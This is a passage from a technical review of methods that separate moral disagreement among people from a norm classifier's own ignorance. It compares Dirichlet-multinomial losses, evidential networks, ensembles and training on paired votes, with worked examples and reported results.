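At a mean of 0.5, the chance that two votes both pick a given label runs from 25%, when the concentration is very high, to 50%, when it is close to 0. Two beliefs with the same mean but different concentrations therefore predict different votes. If the true shares among the cases that a model treats alike follow a Dirichlet distribution, the loss of Lourie and colleagues is lowest on average when both the mean and the concentration are right. More votes per case reveal more of the distribution's shape. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains that k votes per case give access to the first k moments of the shares.

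In their two papers, Bengs and colleagues also make the more fundamental objection that a model would need a sample of vote shares to learn a distribution over them, and that such a sample cannot exist even in principle because each case has only one true set of shares. This is right about a single case, but a norm classifier inevitably treats some different cases alike, and their true shares can differ. Several votes on each of those cases provide a noisy sample of the kind that Bengs and colleagues thought impossible.

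Part of the objection holds for any number of votes. Losses that average over the model's own distribution still reward false certainty. On a 5–5 vote, the loss is 10 for a flat distribution and 6.9 for certainty in 0.5. Lourie and colleagues avoid this by averaging the probability of the whole vote before taking the logarithm. But the complaint about sample size still applies to their Dirichlet-multinomial loss. Bengs and colleagues reasonably require a model's reported ignorance to shrink as it sees more data, and the loss has no term that would make this happen, as the four surrogacy anecdotes show. Bengs and colleagues think this requires Bayesian learning, with a prior that represents the model's beliefs before it sees any data.

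### Evidential models in practice

Later work found the same problems in trained networks. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) built a small prediction task with known true probabilities. To measure how uncertain a model should be, they trained an ordinary network separately on each of 100 fresh samples of data and recorded how much its predictions varied. They then trained evidential networks on single labels and compared the uncertainty those networks reported with that variation.

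Networks trained with an averaging loss became almost completely certain. A penalty widened their distributions, but not to the right width, and changing its weight from 0.001 to 0.5 barely changed the mismatch. With the loss that averages probabilities first, which for one vote is the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, the parameters varied widely across 40 training runs on the same 1,000 examples, as one would expect if the data contain no information about the concentration.

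Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what several popular evidential losses aim for. With a flat prior and a cross-entropy loss, their formula gives the target

α_k = 1 + p_k / λ

where p_k is the true share of verdict k. Since the shares add up to 1, the concentration is the number of verdicts plus 1/λ. With two verdicts and λ at 0.1, it is 12 for every case, however many examples the model has seen. A number that is the same everywhere can't show where the model is ignorant.

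Despite this, the methods are still in use. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes one and sets the weight of its penalty to 1.0 for one image dataset and 0.01 for another. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) acknowledges that performance and uncertainty are highly sensitive to such design choices. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which predicts what people click on in search results, found a similar collapse into certainty. It responds by adding a penalty and stopping training early, and treats the result as a useful heuristic, which seems fair. A heuristic can still rank cases from more to less uncertain, and Jürgens and colleagues point out that many applications need only a ranking. But a rule such as "defer when ignorance exceeds 0.3 bits" depends on the number itself being meaningful.

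Models can estimate their uncertainty better when they learn from several votes per item. *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) used all of the annotators' labels for each spoken utterance to train a network that predicts a separate Dirichlet distribution for each one. Adding a soft-label loss to the Dirichlet loss made training more stable and improved the uncertainty estimates. A norm classifier could combine the two losses in the same way.

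### Whether concentration falls where the model errs

If the layer works as Lourie and colleagues intended, the concentration should be low where the predicted shares are far from the votes. They don't test this in the main text or the appendices. They plot the predicted distribution for two examples, and otherwise they score the Dirichlet models on F1 and cross-entropy, where these models roughly tied with soft labels. Both scores depend only on the mean of the predicted distribution, so changing the concentrations would not affect them.

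The data would allow a simple test on the held-out pairs of actions for which the model predicts about 0.5, each of which has ten votes. If the concentration is very high, the recorded shares should scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, from chance alone. If the concentration is 2, the standard deviation should be about 32 points. Sorting the pairs by predicted concentration would show whether the scatter differs in this way.

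The closest thing to such a test used about 16,000 short video clips of faces, each with ten votes on which of seven expressions it shows. Wang and colleagues trained the same network on these clips with a soft-label loss and with the Dirichlet-multinomial loss. The two versions did about equally well at predicting the majority answer (71.6% and 71.8%) and the vote shares. But with soft labels, a misclassified clip had a lower concentration than a correctly classified one only 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, this rose to 64%.

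The network did learn something from the counts, though not very much. When Wang and colleagues let a system refuse the fifth of clips with the lowest concentration, it was wrong on 24.1% of the rest. Refusing the clips with the lowest softmax confidence, which needs no second-order prediction, left an error rate of 21.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to the concentration, because a clip with a 4–3–3 vote is easy to misclassify even for a model that predicts the vote shares exactly, and a pure measure of ignorance *should* miss such errors. But the Dirichlet estimate of ignorance had a correlation of 0.38 with the entropy of the human votes. Hard clips may well be both divisive and difficult to learn, but this correlation does not show a clean separation between ignorance and disagreement. Wang and colleagues warn that poor video quality or a badly fitting model can also lower the concentration.

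In a simulation with known concentrations, soft labels produced estimates that had no correlation with the true values, while estimates from the Dirichlet-multinomial loss had a correlation of 0.62. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of votes, the correlation rose from 0.20 with five votes to 0.41 with twenty. Scruples has five votes for each training pair and a median of eight for each anecdote, which is towards the low end of that range.

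### Beliefs that a Dirichlet cannot express

Suppose a model has narrowed a case to two readings. On one reading, 90% of people would condemn the act, and on the other, 10% would. A Dirichlet over two verdicts can't represent this because it can't have separate peaks at 10% and 90%. With a mean of 0.5, it has a single peak at 50% if the concentration is above 2, is flat at exactly 2, and peaks at 0% and 100% below 2.

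The nearest substitute, with the same mean and spread, has a concentration of 0.56. It predicts a 3–2 split among five voters 16% of the time, while the true figure is 8%. Its estimate of disagreement is 0.41 bits instead of 0.47, a small error for an agent that only wants to know roughly how ignorant the model is. The substitute is less useful for learning what the model is unsure about, because it treats near-unanimity as the most likely outcome, which neither reading predicts.

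*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the Dirichlet with a more general distribution that can have several peaks. For two verdicts, this is a mixture of two ordinary Dirichlets, which can centre on, for example, 10% and 90%. Having several votes becomes more important with this distribution, because the data must determine where the peaks are as well as the overall spread.

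### Unfamiliar cases

Training constrains the concentration only on cases like those in the training data, which is a more serious problem for an agent. On an unfamiliar case, the layer exponentiates whatever the network outputs. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work noting that the resulting parameters can take arbitrary values on unseen data. A norm classifier trained on quarrels between roommates might return 0.5 with a concentration of 40 for a question about organ donation, and an agent would take this to mean that people are known to be split.

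*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes high uncertainty away from the training data as an intentional design choice, which comes from the prior and the penalty rather than the votes. But the penalty doesn't guarantee this uncertainty is right. In the experiment by Jürgens and colleagues, the evidential networks were especially far from the right uncertainty in the region without data.

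Some evidential methods supply what the votes do not by training on deliberately unfamiliar examples and rewarding a flat distribution there, though a developer would have to guess which moral questions the agent will meet. Others estimate how densely the training cases cluster around a new case and set the concentration accordingly. Wang and colleagues combined the concentration with three other signals, including image quality and the stability of the prediction. On a different set of videos, their system refused 41% of clips showing kinds of expression absent from its training data and 14% of those showing familiar ones. The result is encouraging, but it does not show how much the concentration contributed.

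Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential models are best understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs and quantify uncertainty poorly even when they detect such inputs well. They attribute this to relying on a single trained network, which ignores uncertainty about which network the data support. They propose training several networks on resampled data, measuring how much their predictions differ, and then training one network to reproduce that spread.

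## The view that disagreement among trained models reveals ignorance

The votes in a training set never determine a single norm classifier. If researchers train the same network twice from different random starting points, the two copies will predict somewhat different vote shares. The votes have presumably settled the prediction only where the copies agree. Many researchers therefore train several models and use the differences between their predictions to measure ignorance. Unlike the concentration learned from vote counts, this measure shrinks as training data accumulate. Its great weakness is that the models can all agree and still be wrong.

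### How to get several models

The most direct method is an ensemble, whose members usually learn from the same data but begin with different random weights. *Monte Carlo dropout* takes less computation. It uses one network and switches off a random selection of its units for each prediction. Its estimates depend heavily on the share of units the developer chooses to switch off, and *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes them as less well calibrated than those of ensembles.

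Researchers often treat both methods as rough versions of Bayesian inference, which gives every possible model a weight:

P(model | votes) ∝ P(model) · P(votes | model)

A model gets a high weight if it was plausible before anyone voted and it predicts the recorded votes well. Nobody can compute these weights exactly for a large network. *Bayesian sampling* instead draws a collection of models in which high-weight models appear more often.

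An example shows how this accounts for the amount of data. If every vote share from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, ignorance is 0.28 bits. It falls to 0.06 bits after a 5–5 vote and to less than 0.001 bits after a 500–500 vote, while the prediction stays at 0.5.

### Splitting the entropy

Once there are several models, the entropy recipe from the opening section applies directly. With M models, where p_m is the set of vote shares that model m predicts and p̄ is their average,

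H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ D(p_m‖p̄)

The terms are total uncertainty, disagreement and ignorance, in that order. Ignorance is therefore the average divergence of the models' predictions from their mean prediction, and it is zero only if all the models make the same prediction. The table gives the values in bits for three sets of five models.

| Predicted share for "wrong" | Average | Total | Disagreement | Ignorance |
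|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

(Five models can't divide evenly. With an even split between 0.05 and 0.95, the average would be 0.5 and the ignorance 0.71.)

Read literally, the second row indicates that people nearly agree, since every model predicts a 95/5 split in one direction or the other. In the third row, the models differ even about how divided people are. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes calibrating the two estimates separately, advises treating both patterns as high ignorance. That seems sensible, because an estimate of disagreement is only as reliable as the models that produce it, and models whose predictions conflict can't all be right.

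### The case for comparing models

The method is attractive mainly because it doesn't need repeated votes. One vote per case is enough to train five networks and compare them, though not enough for a network to learn its concentration. The method also combines easily with soft labels, because each network can learn from vote shares in the usual way. Averaging the networks' predictions can also make them more accurate. When Johnson and colleagues tested eight networks on the photographs that Peterson and colleagues had collected, the average prediction had a divergence of 0.15 from people's answers, compared with 0.18 for a single network.

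Comparing models may also help with unfamiliar cases. Networks trained on votes about quarrels between roommates will make similar predictions about roommates, but they may disagree about organ donation. If they do, an agent gets a warning that a single network's concentration might not give.

But how much the models disagree depends on which models the developer considers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with points of two classes on a plane. Every straight line that separates the two classes in the training data puts one new point in the same class, so its class seems certain. If the developer also allows curves, some fit the training data equally well but put the new point in the other class, so its class becomes uncertain even though the data haven't changed. Developers who fine-tune five copies of one language model are considering a fairly narrow set of models.

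### A test on emotions

Inoshita and Ueno compared these methods on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments. Three to five annotators labelled each comment using 28 categories, such as admiration, annoyance and grief. Every method used the same frozen language model and trained only a linear layer on top of it. The four methods were a single layer, dropout with 20 passes, an ensemble of five layers and a Bayesian sampler.

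The sampler ran eight cycles of 2,500 training steps. For the first three-quarters of each cycle, it moved the layer's weights towards a good fit in gradually smaller steps. For the last quarter, it added random noise to each step and saved five versions of the layer. Inoshita and Ueno discarded the versions from the first two cycles, which left 30.

The table shows results on the validation set. Distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions and the annotators' votes. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The correlations are between estimated and real disagreement.

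| Method | Distance, soft labels | Correlation, soft labels | Correlation, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 0.535 | 0.209 | 0.273 |
| Dropout | 0.538 | 0.250 | 0.308 |
| Ensemble | 0.528 | 0.290 | 0.359 |
| Bayesian sampler | 0.490 | 0.489 | 0.556 |

The sampler came first in every column, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They compare whole emotions, so they show whether the model's estimate is higher for the emotions that annotators dispute most often, but an agent would need to know which comments annotators dispute. Only 23 emotions had enough examples to include, and the 95% interval for the sampler's correlation of 0.489 runs from 0.10 to 0.78. On the test set, the correlation fell to 0.336 with soft labels and 0.417 with hard labels, though the sampler stayed ahead. Hard labels gave a higher correlation than soft labels for all four methods, so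 learning the vote shares doesn't explain the sampler's success.

The advantage in distance is fragile too. Temperature scaling lowered the ensemble's distance to 0.470 and raised the sampler's from 0.490 to 0.528. On the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sampler scored 2.33 and the other methods about 1.5. Inoshita and Ueno write that this measure gives the same ranking, but a higher divergence means a worse fit. Their appendix suggests a reason. On 1,544 comments that had gone to an extra annotator because the first three disagreed, the sampler gave almost no probability to emotions that only a minority had chosen. With hard labels, the ensemble was closer than the sampler to the votes on these comments. A norm classifier with this flaw would overlook minority views when people disagree.

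Nothing so far tests the estimate of ignorance. If ignorance is the uncertainty that more data would remove, then labelling the comments on which the model is most ignorant should improve it efficiently. Inoshita and Ueno chose 500 new training comments this way in each of 20 rounds. In three runs, accuracy ended at 0.297, 0.084 and 0.201, compared with about 0.46 when they chose by total uncertainty and about 0.45 when they chose at random. They attribute the low accuracy to an excess of rare emotions in the chosen comments. The model may well have been ignorant about grief, which had only 77 training examples, but training it mostly on rare emotions teaches it little about common ones.

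The ignorance estimate wasn't very good at spotting errors either. The sampler's estimate was higher for a misclassified comment than for a correctly classified one 64% of the time, and the ensemble's only 53% of the time (chance would be 50%). The sampler's total uncertainty reached 70%, but its estimate of disagreement alone did too, so adding ignorance didn't improve the result. This is partly to be expected, because many of the errors will be on divisive comments.

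The comparison also put the ensemble at a disadvantage. Fitting one linear layer with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights has essentially one best solution, so five layers with different starting points converge towards it and make similar predictions. Ensembles of whole networks might do better. The results may not carry over to Scruples either, because labelling the emotion in a short comment is quite unlike judging who is to blame in a long story.

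### Learning disagreement separately

The standard method estimates ignorance and disagreement from the same set of predictions. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) takes the two estimates from different parts of the model. The system first predicts simple attributes of a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and uses these to predict an overall label. Five small networks on top of a shared language model each predict the attributes. The range of their predictions gives an interval, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and the variance of their predictions is the estimate of ignorance. A separate output learns from annotators' labels to predict disagreement.

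On restaurant reviews, the ignorance estimate had a correlation of 0.287 with the system's errors, compared with 0.189 for a similar system with an ordinary ensemble. The correlation fell to 0.198 when Mukherjee and colleagues removed some of the variety among the five networks by giving them all the same dropout rate.

The disagreement estimate correlated at 0.785 with the annotators' labels. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the separate output and relied on the ensemble alone, the correlation fell to 0.356. A different training loss that didn't use annotators' labels raised it only to 0.523. These results suggest that although an ensemble can estimate ignorance without repeated votes, it estimates disagreement much better with them.

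Even the 0.785 correlation may partly reflect the system's ability to tell whether a review mentions an attribute. The target on the reviews was the share of annotators who answered "unknown" about an attribute, and if a review never mentions noise, for example, they may all answer "unknown" and so agree completely. On GoEmotions, the correlation with disagreement was only about 0.2, and the ignorance estimate's correlation with errors was 0.1 or less. On a hate speech dataset, which is closer to moral judgment, these correlations reached 0.46 and 0.29.

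### When all the models miss the same thing

Suppose five models all fail to account for the sentence about permission in the anecdotes about driving off in a roommate's car. For a driver who had permission, they output 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The entropy formula gives nearly 1 bit of moral disagreement and less than 0.001 bits of model ignorance. An agent would confidently conclude that the community is evenly split, when only 5% of people condemn the driver.

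A little algebra shows where the error went. If p is the true share, p_m is model m's prediction and p̄ is the average prediction, then

average of (p_m − p)² = (p̄ − p)² + average of (p_m − p̄)²

The last term is the spread of the models around their own average, which anyone can compute from the predictions. The term before it is the error common to all the models, and computing it requires the true share. In the example, the common error is 0.2025 and the spread is 0.0002, so the spread is about a thousandth of the total. More such anecdotes would shrink the spread towards zero but leave the common error unchanged.

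A similar split holds for cross-entropy and other standard losses. Jiménez and colleagues trace much of the shared error to regularisation, which deliberately favours simpler patterns so that a network can learn from limited data. Five networks regularised in the same way will tend to miss the same complicated patterns.

Johnson and colleagues measured how much ignorance an ensemble can miss. For their eight networks, the estimate of ignorance (the variance of the predictions) averaged 0.014, while the squared error against people's answers was 0.053. They then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each image. The error rose to 0.148, but the estimate stayed at 0.014. The ensemble's ordinary calibration error was also the same on both tasks, so a developer checking either number would not have seen that the model had become much worse. Their method, which trains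 a network on pairs of votes, gave far more accurate estimates on both tasks.

Norm classifiers seem especially prone to this problem. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, so every member of an ensemble inherits that model's gaps. There is also less reason to expect the members to disagree on unfamiliar cases, since they may all share the same mistaken assumption about, for example, organ donation.

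Disagreement within an ordinary ensemble also misses some ignorance because all the networks learn from the same examples. If the data contain four anecdotes about surrogacy contracts, all five networks see the same four, and their differences can't show how the predictions would have changed with another four. Jiménez and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of 20 fresh datasets, and found that predictions varied more across all 200 networks than an ordinary ensemble's estimate suggested. Training each network on a resampled version of the data, as Shen and colleagues recommend, should help in principle, but the estimates in these experiments were still too low. Jiménez and colleagues advise developers to treat such estimates as a lower bound on ignorance and to check for shared error separately.

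One possible remedy is to combine models with different origins, which may have different blind spots. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 judged 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, and any two of them gave the same verdict 63% to 77% of the time. But the models were giving their own verdicts and had not been trained to predict the forum's votes, so their differences may reflect the values that developers trained into them as much as ignorance of what the forum thinks. Even where all four agree, they could share a mistake.

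*Can we trust our models?* (2026) offers a partial defence. It accepts that the spread of a calibrated model can't include the shared error, but argues that developers can still trust a model locally, wherever its ignorance estimates are themselves calibrated. Finding those places is difficult. As Ahdritz and colleagues point out, the usual guarantee for Bayesian methods requires the true pattern to be among the models under consideration, which is often impossible to test. Developers can instead compare an ensemble's estimates with real votes, but this check requires several votes on each case, which the ensemble doesn't otherwise need.

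### No ensemble trained on moral votes

No one appears to have published a study that trains an ensemble, or samples a posterior, on Scruples or a similar set of moral judgments and uses the differences between models to measure ignorance. Lourie and colleagues relied on the Dirichlet-multinomial layer. The closest work is *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, in which Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of classifier on 450 moral dilemmas to predict which of 15 ethical theories best fits each one. A fourth model merged the three predictions into one. Aijaz and colleagues measured the entropy of the merged prediction, which is total uncertainty, and didn't use the differences between the classifiers.

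*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) also combines several models, each based on a different ethical theory, but its aim is to handle uncertainty about which theory is correct. A utilitarian model might label an act wrong and a Kantian one label it permissible even if neither lacks information about public opinion. Similarly, if a developer trained each member of an ensemble on a different group's votes, the members' differences would partly reflect disagreement among people. It is reasonable to interpret differences among members as ignorance only when they are all trained on the same community's votes.

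Scruples could provide a simple test of the method. If an ensemble estimates its ignorance accurately, its average estimated ignorance on held-out anecdotes should roughly equal the gap between its loss and the BEST estimate. That gap was about 0.42 bits for the Dirichlet version of RoBERTa. If Lourie and colleagues are right that models struggle to follow the stories, the members of an ensemble may well misread the same ones, and their average estimated ignorance would then be far below the gap.

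## The view that the split must be learned from repeated votes on the same case

On this view, a model can learn to separate disagreement from ignorance only if its training data include several independent votes on the same case. If every network in an ensemble fails to use the sentence about permission to borrow the car, comparing the networks won't reveal the mistake. Pairs of votes would reveal it, because two people who read the whole anecdote will nearly always agree about the driver, whereas a community that was really split would produce many pairs who disagree. The mathematics is sound, and on photographs the resulting estimates are much better than an ensemble's. But the votes must be independent, which is doubtful for a public forum, and the guarantees don't extend to unfamiliar cases.

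### What a second opinion adds

Ahdritz and colleagues make the argument with X-rays. A model may give a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast because doctors would disagree about the scan, or because it can't distinguish scans that clearly need a cast from scans that clearly don't. A second doctor's opinion on each scan shows which explanation is correct.

The same goes for moral verdicts. We can code "wrong" as 1 and "not wrong" as 0, take a large set of cases for which a classifier outputs 0.5, and ask two people about each case.

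| Two votes on one case | Every case evenly split | Half clearly wrong, half clearly fine |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 25% | 50% |
| 01 | 25% | 0% |
| 10 | 25% | 0% |
| 11 | 25% | 50% |

With one vote per case, both columns would produce equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and collecting a million more cases would not help.

Johnson and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Rina Foygel Barber that makes this limit precise. Suppose each case has one vote and a method must give a valid range for the true vote share without assuming anything about the data. Barber showed that the range must also have a high probability of containing the next vote, which is either 0 or 1. So even if a community is evenly split on every case, no such method can report a narrow range around 50%.

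Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, found the same limit for models that predict numbers. They trained networks to predict two measurements of the same quantity. If the measurements are independent and the model is calibrated, the covariance between the two predicted values equals the model's ignorance. If the second measurement is a copy of the first, the covariance equals total uncertainty, so the model can't separate ignorance from noise. In a simulation with noisy data in the middle of the range, a network trained on copies gave its highest ignorance estimates there, while a network trained on independent pairs gave high estimates only outside the range of its training data.

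### Predicting one vote from another

Johnson and colleagues turned the idea into a training method. The network learns to predict two people's votes on the same case, with cross-entropy loss applied to the pair. Its output gives the probability of the first vote and the probability of the second given the first. They compare this to letting a student peek at a classmate's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. If the model has the right vote share for a case, seeing one person's vote doesn't improve its prediction of the next person's. If it has merged different kinds of cases, the first vote helps it predict the second by indicating which kind this is.

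A new case needs no votes at all. The developer supposes that one person gave verdict y and checks how much this raises the model's probability that another person would give it too:

V(y) = p(y) · [p(y|y) − p(y)]

p(y) is the probability of verdict y before seeing any vote, and p(y|y) is the probability that the next vote is y after one vote for y. When every case is evenly split, the next vote is still 50% likely to be "wrong" after one vote for "wrong", so V = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. When the model has merged cases that everyone calls wrong with cases that no one does, the next vote is certain to match the first, so V = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

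For the borrowed cars, where 5% of voters condemn the drivers with permission and 95% condemn those without it, one vote for "wrong" raises the probability of another on the same case to 90.5%. V is therefore 0.2025, which equals the squared error of a model that outputs 0.5 for every case. The five networks that shared this blind spot had a spread of only 0.0002.

It is easy to see why the formula works. Suppose the model can't tell a group of cases apart, and let pᵢ be the true share for verdict y on case i. Two independent votes on that case are both for y with probability pᵢ². A model that predicts pairs correctly on average must therefore give the pair (y, y) the average of pᵢ². Subtracting the square of the average share leaves

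V(y) = average of pᵢ² − (average of pᵢ)²

which is the variance of the true shares within the group. Johnson and colleagues call a model *second-order calibrated* if its predicted shares match the average true shares in each such group and its reported variances and covariances match theirs. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of votes, so developers can use standard training methods. (The Dirichlet layer of Lourie and colleagues is a restricted version of the same idea, in which a single concentration controls how much one vote changes the prediction for the next.)

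The variance also limits how far off a prediction is likely to be. For at least 95% of cases, the true share lies within √(V/0.05) of the predicted one. If V is 0.0005, this distance is 10 percentage points. If V is 0.2025, the range covers every share from 0 to 1, which is appropriate for a model that can't distinguish condemned drivers from approved ones.

Subtracting the entropy of the votes from the model's loss gave an average for a whole dataset, but V is specific to each new case. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.5 for many stories about borrowed property and many about abortion. If it often misses a detail in the borrowed-property stories but people are split on the abortion stories, pairs of votes on the same case can train it to output a high V for borrowed property and a low V for abortion.

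### Photographs, digits of pi and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues first tested the method on the photographs for which Peterson and colleagues had collected people's judgments. The networks trained on other photographs with three labels each, then on part of this set. They were tested on 5,000 images from the set, each with at least 50 labels. The harder version uses scrambled images, on which the ensemble's estimate failed to rise. "Estimated" is the average variance the model output, and "actual" is its average squared error against people's answers, both summed over the classes.

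| Method | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The distance-aware network's design helps it detect how different two inputs are. When trained on pairs, it estimated its error to within 4% of the actual value on both versions and was as accurate as the ensemble.

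Matching averages could hide large errors in opposite directions. Johnson and colleagues therefore sorted the predictions into 100 groups by reported variance and compared that variance with the actual squared error in each group. The average gap was 0.009 for the distance-aware network and 0.039 for the ensemble. On the harder version, the gaps were 0.011 and 0.134.

Some networks overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage them.

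In their second test, which used sentences, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of pi" with a randomly chosen true statement about the digit's name, its spelling, or whether it is even. The many possible wordings represent disagreement, since none of them is an error, while ignorance means the model hasn't learned the digit. To separate the two, they divided the probability the model gave a statement by the probability it gave after already seeing that statement once. The chance of picking a particular wording affects both probabilities equally and cancels out, which leaves roughly the chance that the statement is true.

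These ratios were mostly close to 1 for digit 236, which the model had learned. For digit 2,506, which it had not learned, "That's an even number" scored 0.53, about right for a guess, and "That's the number six" scored 0.29. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was generally slightly below what the ratios implied. But a garbled answer, "That's spelled E two", scored 4,900 on a measure that should never exceed 1. Johnson and colleagues recommend discarding such answers.

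The third test is the closest to an agent's problem. An agent had to cross a grid with a frozen lake in the middle, and one random patch of the lake was unsafe. A model learned from pairs of routes by experts who always knew where the patch was, but the model was shown the patch only half the time. If it had only imitated the experts, it would have crossed the lake at random whenever the patch was hidden. But both routes in a pair avoided the same patch, so one expert's route was a clue to the other's. A rule rejected any route whose ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05. When the patch was hidden, routes over the ice had low ratios, so the rule kept only routes around the lake. When the patch was visible, the model crossed the ice, though the rule occasionally rejected a safe route. Johnson and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and a test on one small grid can't show more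 than that.

### More than two votes

The variance of the true shares can be estimated from two votes per case, but their full distribution cannot. Suppose half the cases in a group are each condemned by 10% of people and the other half by 90%. The variance of these shares is 0.16. It would also be 0.16 if people were evenly split on 36% of the cases and unanimous on the rest, condemning half of those and not the other half. The two groups can be distinguished with more votes per case.

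Ahdritz and colleagues define the ideal as *higher-order calibration*. A model has it if each second-order prediction matches the distribution of true vote shares among the cases that receive it. If the model predicts "10% or 90%, at even odds" for a thousand cases, then about 500 should be cases that 10% of people condemn, and the rest should be cases that 90% condemn.

They prove that the usual entropy split is then accurate. The model's estimate of disagreement equals the average true disagreement over the cases that receive the same prediction. Its estimate of ignorance equals the average divergence of those cases' true shares from their mean. The theorem holds regardless of how moral opinions arise or what kind of network predicts them.

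No one can observe true shares, so Ahdritz and colleagues use a version based on k votes per case. A model that predicts the distribution of k votes perfectly can still differ from the ideal by up to

(number of verdicts) / (2√k)

on a scale from 0 to 2. With two verdicts, the bound is 0.35 for eight votes and 0.1 for a hundred. With the five verdicts of the Scruples anecdotes and eight votes, it is 0.88, which isn't much of a guarantee.

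Splitting the uncertainty doesn't require the whole distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues recommend replacing the usual entropy with *Brier entropy*, 4p(1 − p), where p is the share for "wrong". Like the usual entropy, it runs from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split, and the two never differ by more than 0.15. Its advantage is that it is twice the probability that two people disagree about a case, 2p(1 − p). Doubling the fraction of pairs of votes that differ therefore gives the average disagreement directly.

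For example, suppose a model outputs 0.5 for 400 held-out cases with two votes each, and the two votes differ on 120 of them, or 30%. Disagreement is twice that, 0.6. Total uncertainty is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, which leaves 0.4 for ignorance. Ignorance is always four times V, so V is 0.1 here. With 400 cases, chance would move these estimates by at most about 0.1 in 95% of samples. The formal guarantee by Ahdritz and colleagues requires about 74,000 cases for the same precision because it has to cover the worst case.

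Johnson and colleagues trained a network on pairs from the start, but a developer can also add the information afterwards. Ahdritz and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, for which one vote per case is enough.
2. Group held-out cases that receive similar predictions, such as 0.60 to 0.65 for "wrong".
3. Collect k votes on each of these cases and record how they divide.
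4. For a new case, replace the classifier's single prediction with the collection of divisions recorded for its group.

Only the held-out cases need repeated votes, which makes this much cheaper than collecting several votes on every training case.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested this on the same photographs and on about 36,000 pictures of faces, each with ten votes on the emotion shown. The table gives the average error in estimated disagreement. The last column covers networks trained directly on groups of votes.

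| Votes per image | Photographs, added afterwards | Faces, added afterwards | Faces, trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 | 0.418 |
| 3 | | 0.217 | 0.369 |
| 4 | | 0.139 | 0.355 |
| 5 | 0.158 | | |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 | |
| 50 | 0.026 | | |

An ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308 on the photographs. Using two votes per image gave the same error, and using five halved it. The ensemble was, however, slightly more accurate at naming the objects (93% against 91%).

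The method is supposed to need only two votes per case, but it did rather badly with two here because these experiments used the usual entropy of the recorded votes, which is too low in small samples. On an evenly split case, two votes agree half the time, so their entropy averages 0.5 bits instead of 1. Doubling the fraction of mixed pairs avoids this bias. The results for ten votes on faces and fifty on photographs look slightly better than they should, because Ahdritz and colleagues treated the shares in roughly that many recorded votes as the true shares.

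### What the guarantees leave out

All of these guarantees concern averages over cases that receive the same prediction. Suppose a model outputs 0.5 for 200 cases. People are evenly split on 100 of them, and the other 100 are clear cases of opposite kinds that the model has merged. If nothing the model has learned separates the split cases from the clear ones, it will report a V of 0.125 for every case, when the correct value is 0 for the split cases and 0.25 for the clear ones. An agent would conclude that it is moderately ignorant about each case, which fairly summarizes what the model has learned but is wrong for every individual case.

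Averaging also limits how well the method handles scarce data. The estimates in the four-step version come from held-out cases, so they include errors from having too few training examples as well as from merging cases. This improves on fitting a concentration to the training votes. But if only four cases in a group of thousands involve surrogacy contracts, the model's ignorance about surrogacy hardly affects the group's average.

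The four-step method has no guarantee on unfamiliar cases. A classifier trained on quarrels between roommates might output 0.5 for a question about organ donation. The method would then assign that question the same mixture of disagreement and ignorance as the roommate quarrels that also received 0.5, which could be completely wrong. Ahdritz and colleagues list how to detect unfamiliar inputs as an open question, and Foglia and colleagues warn that their theorems don't apply to such inputs.

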